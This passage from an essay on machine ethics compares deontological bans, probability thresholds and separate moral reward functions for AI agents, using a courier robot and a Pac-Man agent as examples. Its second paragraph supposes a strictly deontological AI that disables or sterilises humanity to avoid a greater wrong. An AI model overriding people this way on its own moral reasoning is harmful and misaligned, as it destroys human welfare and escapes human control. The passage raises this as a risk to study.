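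The argument from probability is strongest for acts that people almost never want. An absolute ban on trespassing is much harder to justify for the courier robot than a ban on running people over, because an owner would want the robot on her lawn if a child fell into the pond.

D'Alessandro argues that deontological AI carries risks of its own. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for conferring benefits. Every new person suffers some harm, so a system that applied this principle strictly might conclude that having children is wrong. If it also expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new minds, it might disable or sterilise humanity first to avoid taking part in a greater wrong. The robot that trespasses now to prevent its own later entries reasons the same way.

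D'Alessandro thinks adding a few strict safety rules to such a theory would not necessarily help. If the theory requires the system to discourage people from having children and the safety rules forbid this, the system has no coherent way to proceed. He also objects that a simple probability threshold gives no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts, such as causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

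Barrington's rule can answer the last objection, because the expected weights of those two acts differ enormously even after rounding. It answers the worry about future violations less clearly, because if an outcome's weight includes what the agent will do later, the rule favours the agent killing once now over killing twice later. But D'Alessandro mainly objects to systems guided by a whole deontological theory, while Barrington proposes only some bans on especially harmful acts. Such bans seem safer, provided they limit what the system does and don't give it the goal of minimising its own violations.

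### When obedience counts as moral

A system might respect every limit without behaving morally in any interesting sense. Knoks and Slavkovik, who want a separate reward function for morality, consider an agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained to play *Pac-Man* without eating ghosts. One policy maximised the game's points, another followed rewards inferred from demonstrations of good behaviour, and an algorithm chose between them at each step. The inferred rewards were −0.97 for eating one kind of ghost but small positive numbers for eating dots, so they combined the game's goals with the norm against eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore don't count the agent's behaviour as moral, even when it eats no ghosts.

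The objection also applies to a courier robot trained on a single sum of parcel points and penalties. If the designer keeps the ethical score E as a separate function, the same route is morally right, because no policy scores higher on E. The verdict then depends on whether the designer kept E separate and not on the robot's conduct, which may seem odd. But the separate score has a practical use, since it lets people check whether the robot still complies after the parcels become more valuable.

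Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a number cannot fully represent moral reasons, even when it is kept as a separate score. Promises and harms are different kinds of reasons, and people cite them to explain why an act was right, but a single moral reward records only how much better or worse the act is. If asked why it kept off the lawn, the courier could report that doing so maximised its reward, but not that the owner had asked it to. The reason-based agent could at least cite the rule it applied, although somebody would still have to judge whether the rule was good.
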